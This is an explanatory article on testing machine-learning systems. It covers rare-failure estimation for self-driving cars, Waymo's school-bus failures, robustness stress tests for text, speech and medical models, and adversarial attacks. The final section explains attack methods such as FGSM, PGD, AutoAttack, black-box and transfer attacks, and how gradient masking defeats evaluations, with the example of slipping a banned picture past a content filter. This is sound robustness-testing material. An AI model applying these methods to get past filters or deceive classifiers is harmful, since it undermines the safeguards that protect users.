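| Anything else | 99.89% | 0% | 25% | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.3, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of 0.03%. The standard error is about 6% of that rate. Random testing would need roughly 860,000 signs to be as precise.

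If the tester doesn't think of snow and leaves it at its real share of 0.01%, with 50% of the test still on low sun, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 signs has snow on it. The tester then sees about 100 failures, all in low sun, and reports a rate of 0.020% with a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.024%, well below the true rate of 0.03%. In the remaining cases, usually a single snowy sign turns up, with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 0.12%, four times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but testers don't repeat the test often enough to benefit from this.

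The narrow interval makes this dangerous. The tester calculates it from the failures that occurred, so it can't account for the kind that $q$ left out. Repeating the test with a very different $q$ is a reasonable check. So is looking at the largest weights, because an estimate that depends on one or two heavily weighted failures is unreliable.

An error in $p$ is harder to correct. If snow covers signs three times as often as the tester believes, its estimated contribution will be a third of the true value, whatever $q$ is. Testers also have the least data on how often rare conditions occur.

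Long simulations are also difficult because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step. With 100 steps whose weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000. Weights that vary this much make an estimate nearly useless. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses neural networks to choose a better $q$ for problems with many variables. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses reinforcement learning for systems that make a sequence of decisions.

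### Traffic trained to test a car

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the weights under control by changing very little of the simulated traffic. Most vehicles follow patterns learned from recordings of real traffic. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes an aggressive move, such as cutting in. If the vehicle doesn't make the move, it behaves like ordinary traffic.

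Training this network with ordinary reinforcement learning fails because almost every time step of a drive contains no useful information about crashes. Feng and colleagues estimated the danger at each time step from the chance of a crash within about a second. They deleted the safe time steps from the training data and joined the rest together. For drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. The reward depends on the weights $p/q$ of the crashes, so the network learns to make the crash rate estimate more precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

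They measured efficiency by the number of test drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
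| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The evidence for the first row is good. As a check, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, and the crash rate agreed with the weighted estimate from the trained traffic. But those drives produced only about 37 crashes, so the check would miss an error of 10% or 20%, and it is even weaker for any single type of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the testing needed fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights and some added little information.

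The track figures need more caution. The baseline of 25 million drives must come from a calculation or a simulation, since nobody drove a real car around a track that many times. If it comes from the estimated crash rate, overlooking some crashes would make the method look faster, because a lower crash rate would require more ordinary drives. Feng and colleagues found an underestimate of this kind when, for comparison, they ran a variant of their training in which the traffic that generated the training data changed as the network learned. The simulated crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low, as in the example of the snowy signs. Their mathematical analysis had given them reason to expect this, so their main method collects the training data with a fixed pattern of traffic.

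The tests also cover only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other conditions, which would require a lot of data on how often those conditions occur. Later work has continued this line of research. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive testing. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a map of the risk around the car to give a learning program feedback at every step instead of only after a crash.

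### Generated worlds and real roads

The simulators above move vehicles around a map. Generative simulators also produce the data the car's sensors would record, so engineers can test whether the car recognizes an unusual object. Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced one called GAIA-2 in 2025. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, followed with the Waymo World Model in 2026. Waymo says engineers can describe a scene in words and receive matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), even for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

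Such a simulator is useful for finding failures, but a scene made to order has no known probability $p(x)$, so a car's failure in 3 of 100 generated tornadoes doesn't give a failure rate that a regulator could use. The generator could also cause a failure by producing unrealistic data. If the generated lidar data show an elephant with no back legs, a car that doesn't stop for it may still stop for a real elephant. It is worse when unrealistic data hide a failure, which can happen when a simulated storm is easier to see through than a real one.

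A developer can measure this gap by rebuilding a sample of simulated scenes on a track and counting how many results recur. The sample should include passes as well as failures, so that it can reveal failures the simulator missed. Published evidence of this kind is scarce compared with developers' demonstrations. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues argue that purely virtual tests leave out flaws in real driving data, such as inconsistent labels and badly synchronized sensors. They ran path-predicting networks on live data from an Audi at three real crossings, without letting the networks steer. Small deliberate changes to the networks' inputs moved the predicted end point by up to about 8 metres. Accurate predictions can therefore be fragile with real data too, but Mohan and colleagues didn't test whether failures from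 a simulator recur on the road.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

A developer can also start with a failure from real traffic and ask which test should have produced it. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it, although the bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arm meant the car should have stayed stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and expected more cases because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

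Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

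The remedy was an update that stops the software from prioritizing this courtesy over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what the company described as successful validation. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

Random driving was unlikely to reveal the fault before release. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or 1.4 million miles per citation. A 100,000-mile test drive would have had a 93% chance of passing without a citation. The true rate of violations was higher, because the police don't cite every one. The number of encounters with stopped school buses is a better measure than miles, and NHTSA requested that number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

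A fairly simple metamorphic test would probably have caught this fault. A car should stay stopped for a bus with its stop arm out, even if a second bus pulls up behind the car, children take a long time to board, or the car approaches from a side street. A tester could run these variations in simulation with the old and new software and flag every case in which only the new version drives off. The test has to include the whole driving system, because the fault came from the way an older feature used the new method's predictions. An accuracy test of the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement. The test also has to count passing the stop arm as a failure. A search only for crashes, like the one by Feng and colleagues, could have rated the software as safe, since none of these incidents ended in a collision.

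The same test would not have prevented a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a clear, dry morning. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

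Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) puts Atlanta's count at nine since May 2025. The fault described in the recall can't explain any of those nine that happened before the August release.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. The update therefore didn't end the problem, but this doesn't show whether the rate of incidents fell. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If NHTSA's count ran to the end of the school year,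 it included about 24 school weeks after the update, and an unchanged weekly rate would put 73% of the incidents in that period. A majority is therefore consistent with a lower, similar or higher rate. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March.

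To catch the January failure in advance, Waymo would have had to test its remote assistants along with its software. It could show them recorded scenes of school buses through the equipment they normally use, at realistic speed and with sunlight on the buses' lights, and count their wrong answers. It could then feed wrong answers to the car in simulation to see whether it drives off even when its own cameras show flashing red lights.

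## Stress tests for text, speech and medical models

A metamorphic test, like the ones DeepTest ran on steering networks, needs a change to the input and a good reason to believe that the right answer stays the same. Testers also use this design on models that read text, transcribe speech or interpret medical images, but it is often harder to show that the answer should stay the same for these models. A slightly darker stop sign is obviously still a stop sign, but it is less obvious that a patient who writes "sorry to bother you, but my chest hurts a bit" should get the same advice as one who writes "my chest hurts".

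### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from metamorphic testing. They tried it on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Google's commercial classifier had these failure rates:

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
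| Minimum functionality | Writes simple sentences that each need one skill | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should change nothing | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the answer one way | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

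Like other metamorphic tests, the invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes to large language models.

A high failure rate can also come from the test's own assumptions. RoBERTa, a research model, failed 81.8% of the short sentences meant to be neutral, such as "That is a private aircraft." Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive sentiment was between one third and two thirds. RoBERTa had been trained only on examples labelled positive or negative, so it had not learned to give neutral sentences a probability in that range.

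### Typos, padding and rephrasing

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied changes of this kind to standard question sets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two commercial models from 2025 lost, averaged over six multiple-choice sets.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
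| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around it | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas or emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its row, so a typical change does less damage. The paraphrases may make the test too easy, because GPT-4o wrote them and language models tend to tidy up questions when they reword them.

Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it barely more robust. The three most harmful word-level changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of 100 school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, but 70% after the testers added typos.

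*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 28% of its answers on a set of logic questions when typos affected 20% of the characters. On descriptions of patients, it changed at most 3% of its answers, probably because the descriptions contain several clues to the same decision. A version with 4 billion parameters changed 8% of its answers overall, compared with 16% for the smaller model.

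### Patients' messages and treatment advice

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the way patients write affects the advice they get. The team took 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases where gender matters medically. They altered each message in nine ways, including adding typos or extra spaces, swapping gender, and making the tone uncertain or colourful. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

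Language models can answer the same message differently on two occasions. The team therefore measured how often the advice changed between runs on the unaltered message, and subtracted that. These are the remaining increases, in percentage points, for the advice on managing at home:

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change towards less care | Less care when a doctor advised more |
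|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. This overstates the result, because the figure counts changes in both directions. Typos caused no clear overall shift towards recommending less care.

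The study had no doctors read the altered messages, so it couldn't rule out that a dramatic or hesitant tone carries medical information. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of the unaltered cases, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10.1 points when the tone was colourful.

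They then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewording. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average over the four kinds of change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. This is good evidence that the models react to wording that shouldn't matter. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is weaker evidence that they are steadier, because the selection removed the cases where their majority decision had changed.

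The models in this second study tended to recommend too much care, and rewording strengthened that tendency, whereas rewording in the first study led models to recommend less care. The studies used different models and methods, so a hospital can't assume from either one which way rewording will shift its own system's recommendations.

In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Race and gender had no significant effect, but playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7 (Epocrates, *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, 2026).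 If 10% of patients would otherwise have received the less urgent advice, for example, playing down the symptoms would raise that share to about 57%. The 960 replies are much less informative than 960 independent trials because each case accounts for 16 of them.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health's triage failures came from the test format. The test forced the system to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. Their evidence comes from five general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The objection is reasonable, but results from other models can't show how ChatGPT Health would do in a normal conversation.

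### Noise, echo and accents

Speech tests usually report the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. The best systems now average about 4.4% on a public leaderboard, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech (*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026)).

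The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of speech with that of background noise. In decibels, it is $10\log_{10}(P_{\text{speech}}/P_{\text{noise}})$. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 it has ten times, and at 0 they are equal. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) sets out noise levels of 20, 10, 5 and 0 decibels. The software adds random noise and then restores the original loudness, so that a change in volume can't affect the result. At 10 decibels, this noise had little effect on the overall word error rate. For echo, the testers apply the measured acoustics of real rooms, which they group by how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. The median for the middle group is about half a second.

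*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tests how well voice assistants handle financial requests spoken in British accents under different audio conditions. The word error rate was 6.0% on clean recordings, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a telephone line, 20.0% with overlapping speech and 28.6% in the hardest condition, labelled "environment". Models with lower word error rates usually got more requests exactly right (a correlation of −0.93), but for Scottish speakers the correlation was only −0.29. A buyer who chose by average word error rate could therefore end up with a poor assistant for Scottish customers.

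How testers clean up transcripts before scoring also affects the results. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which covers 14 English accents, standardizing the text lowered the word error rate by about one point for every model. Scoring problems can be larger. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) reports that echo raised the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper by 15.5 points in its smallest version and 2.3 in its largest. But it also gives the medium version a word error rate of 30% and a character error rate of 1.9% on clean speech. These figures are inconsistent, because every wrong word contains at least one wrong character. With words of five or six characters, a character error rate of 1.9% allows a word error rate of at most about 10%.

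Short answers are especially hard to transcribe because the recognizer has no surrounding words to use as context. In *CARB* (2026), a dataset of accented replies, single-word answers had error rates of 34–68%. Giving the models the preceding conversation improved overall accuracy, but it also made them more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had given a wrong one. In a language exam, the wrong answer would then be marked correct. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) raises a related problem with using recognizers to judge the clarity of cleaned-up audio, since a model that fills in words from context can hide how bad the sound still is.

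### Rotating a photograph of a mole

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The networks did as well as dermatologists on the usual measures. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Rotation should not affect the diagnosis, because a photograph of a mole has no correct way up. On one test set, the predictions for 16 of 101 lesions crossed the threshold for suspected melanoma in at least one version. The researchers did not vary zoom, but cite an earlier study in which it changed a similar network's predictions.

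Most changes in the estimated probability were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points, but they matter when a lesion is already near the threshold, which was 20.9% for this set. The number of lesions with inconsistent predictions also depends on how many versions of each picture the testers try, because one differing prediction is enough to count a lesion as inconsistent. Ordinary repeat photographs were an even harder test. Of 79 lesions that staff had photographed more than once in the same visit, 24 received inconsistent predictions, even though the training had included rotated, brightened and darkened pictures.

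### Medical questions without the picture

Some stress tests change the input so that the model should no longer be able to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave frontier models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the medical images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

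Many of those questions describe the patient in enough detail to be answered without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed required the image, some as short as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the better behaviour in a clinic.

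Ordinary accuracy hides this shortcut because it gives full credit for a right answer however the model reached it. Suppose a model can answer a share $t$ of the questions from the text alone and gets a share $v$ of the rest right by using the image. Its accuracy is then

$$t + (1-t)\,v.$$

For GPT-5 on the 175 questions, $t$ is 0.377, so $v$ is about 0.46. A model that ignored the text cues and read 66.3% of the images correctly would have the same score, but it would be much more useful for a patient whose case isn't in a journal quiz. The shortcut can also distort comparisons between models. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 16.7 points with images and by 14.0 without them, so most of its lead may not come from reading images.

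The wrong options seem to help GPT-5 answer questions without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant options from other questions, its score fell to 20%. The model had apparently been relying on how the right answer fitted with the original wrong options, or had seen the questions during training.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six question sets, though guessing alone would produce part of that. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on one chest X-ray question set. Without ever receiving an X-ray, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on held-out questions.

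Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested that by swapping in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should change only if the two X-rays differ on the finding in question. Gemma 4 26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 22% when it was the same, so it used the image, but not reliably. Mistral Small 4 changed 15% and 14%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question, which would score 100% on a block of questions where every finding was present.

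### How these tests differ from tests on photographs

Testers can't change text as gradually as they can change images. They can alter a pixel by one brightness step in 255, but the smallest edit to a sentence is a whole character, and adding one letter turns "no pain" into "now pain".

Text also has no agreed scale of severity. Testers report the share of wrong characters, the number of typos in a question, or a setting between 0 and 1. These levels can be far harsher than they sound. If each character has a 20% chance of being wrong, only about a third of five-letter words stay correct, since $0.8^5$ is 0.33. Tone has no unit at all. Speech noise can be measured in decibels, but 10 decibels of steady hiss and 10 decibels of other people talking are different tests.

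Changes in meaning are hard to spot in bulk, so someone has to check samples. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 altered questions for every combination of question set and change, and had three experts label 35 more for the riskiest changes. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information, so changes in meaning can't explain losses of six points or more. The human check is weak for any single combination, because 35 samples without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to 8%.

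Finally, an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, while a language model may not. If a model is right half the time on some question, two runs on identical text will disagree about correctness half the time. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how to separate this randomness from a real effect. They put 10,000 tokens (short chunks of text) of made-up words in front of each question and ran it 20 times with them and 20 times without. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers. Their measure of instability is

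$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Chance alone makes this difference greater than zero. For a question with a true success rate of 50%, two sets of 20 runs differ by about 13 percentage points on average even if the made-up words have no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by drawing both sets from the runs without added words, then subtract it from the measured difference.

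On a set of hard academic questions, the nonsense lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by only 2.1 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points after the correction. For GPT-5.5, the average rose by 0.3 points and the worst tenth fell by 10.0. The averages barely moved because accuracy rose on other questions. The affected questions also differed between models, so a tester can't reuse one model's list for another. Both models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning made it much steadier, though accuracy on some questions fell sharply even at the highest setting.

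## Measuring the worst case with adversarial examples

Typos, background noise and made-up words affect a model at random, but an attacker will search for a change that makes it fail. A worst-case test therefore has to search for such a change too, within agreed rules.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives the example of a model describing a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

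A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker has at most the model's answers. The threat models for three invented attackers might look like this:

| Attacker | May change | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uploading a banned picture to a website | Every pixel of the file, slightly | Whether the site's filter accepts a picture | "Harmless" instead of "banned" |
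| Someone at the roadside with a roll of tape | Part of the sign's surface | Public models similar to the camera's | Any answer except "stop" |
| The camera maker's own tester | Every pixel, within a budget | Everything | The lowest possible accuracy |

White-box tests deliberately give the tester full access to the model, including its weights. Real attackers rarely have the weights, but weights can leak, and a model that is safe only because attackers know too little may fail once they learn more. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes white-box attacks as the most challenging threat and the focus of rigorous evaluation.

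### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Testers usually limit the size of the change $\delta$ in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L∞ budget of 8/255, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, allows each pixel value to change by about 3% of the range in either direction. On the 0-to-255 scale, a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. A person comparing the original and altered pictures sees at most a faint grain in smooth areas such as the sky. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is larger, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the same scale.

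An L2 budget lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones. On a 32×32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its full range or every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. On a 224×224 picture, the same budget spread evenly allows only a third of a step per value, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without the picture size.

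*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of defences against adversarial examples, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits. A change of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 brightness steps and easy to see, but a white digit on a black background stays readable.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

The simplest attack is easy to derive for the kind of linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues considered. Suppose the classifier gives a picture the score $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and reports a stop sign when the score is positive. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible, with no $|\delta_i|$ larger than $\varepsilon$. Each term depends on only one input, so the best choice is to move every input by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight:

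$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i\delta_i = -\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the picture has 3,072 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the score falls by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose the tester moves every input by the same 8 steps but chooses up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by

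$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The aligned change has about 55 times as large an effect, which is the square root of the number of inputs. For a 224×224 colour picture, the ratio is 388. The ratio is somewhat smaller if the weights vary in size. For normally distributed weights, it would be about 44 instead of 55.

Suppose this classifier gives a stop sign a score of 0.5. The attacker can change the answer by moving each value by just over 4 steps. Random noise of 8 steps would need a fluctuation of 29 standard deviations to do the same. Even a million random patterns would probably not include one that moved the score a tenth as far as the attack does, so a noise test can't replace an adversarial one, however long it runs.

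### From one step to AutoAttack

Neural networks aren't linear, but over a very short distance they behave almost as if they were. The gradient of the loss $L$, the error measure that training reduces, shows how fast the loss rises as each input increases. The one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the signs of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

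This costs about as much as one training step on one picture. But the gradient is accurate only close to $x$, and a full step of size $\varepsilon$ may go too far in a direction that stopped being useful halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge and keeps brightness between black and white. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. Taken in one direction, those steps would cover more than twelve times the budget, so the attack has plenty of room to change direction.

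PGD has settings, and a tester who chooses them badly will make a model look better than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robustness to attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, lists its four components:

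| Component | How it works |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Runs PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, using cross-entropy, the usual training loss |
| APGD-DLR | Does the same with a loss that stays the same if the developer multiplies all the model's scores by a constant |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer |
| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's output scores |

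The second loss avoids a numerical problem with cross-entropy. If a developer multiplies a network's final scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but a lead of 1 point becomes a lead of 1,000. The probability of the runner-up is then about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it can't make progress. The network would look almost perfectly robust, even though its decisions hadn't changed.

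Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more than 30 points for eight of those. About three quarters of the published figures were therefore off by 10 points or less, but readers couldn't have known which ones.

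### Attacks without the weights

Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient if the model reports its scores. They raise and then lower one input value slightly, and compare the resulting scores. Doing this for every value in a 32×32 colour picture takes 6,144 queries per gradient, so practical attacks test random combinations of values instead.

An attacker can also create adversarial examples using only the label the model predicts. The attacker starts from a picture that the model assigns to another class and moves it towards the original in small steps, always staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack of this type, estimates the direction of the boundary, takes a step, and then uses a binary search to find the boundary again.

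A service can defend itself by looking for long runs of nearly identical images. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) found that this especially hampers HopSkipJump's direction estimates. HopSkipJump looked stronger than a second attack when run with its default settings, but the second attack often beat it after adapting to the defence. A tester who compares attacks only on their default settings may therefore choose the weaker one.

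Transfer attacks don't require querying the target model. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and relies on the target making the same mistake. Most attacks on commercial vision-language models now work this way.

### Robust accuracy can only go down

For a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ test pictures, measured robust accuracy is

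$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

A picture counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack in $A$, so adding an attack can't raise the measured robust accuracy $\hat{R}$. $\hat{R}$ is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those pictures. A certificate, where one exists, gives a lower bound.

When a model is tested with several attacks, a picture can count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose the sign camera has 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, but reads only 35% of the signs correctly under both. Reporting the strongest single attack would give 60%, but an attacker who could choose the better attack for each sign would reduce accuracy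 to 35%.

Shortcuts in testing can raise measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack that left out FAB, took fewer steps and tested only 2,500 of the 10,000 pictures. Its scores were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Some borderline pictures probably counted as robust because the attack stopped early, but a sample of that size has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so sampling error could also explain the difference. Even the full AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Talluri cites a newer attack that reached lower robust accuracy on 16 of 20 defended models.

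### How evaluations go wrong

The most common serious error is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the sign camera rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But changes of up to 8 steps can push about 44% of evenly spread values across a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 36 steps. To attack the camera, the tester keeps the rounding when calculating the answer but ignores it when calculating the gradient.

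Defences that use randomness cause a similar problem. If the camera resizes each picture by a random amount, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, so the attack has to average over many runs. Defences based on diffusion models, which add noise to a picture and then clean it with an image generator, seemed robust for some years. Talluri reports that their robustness collapsed when other researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

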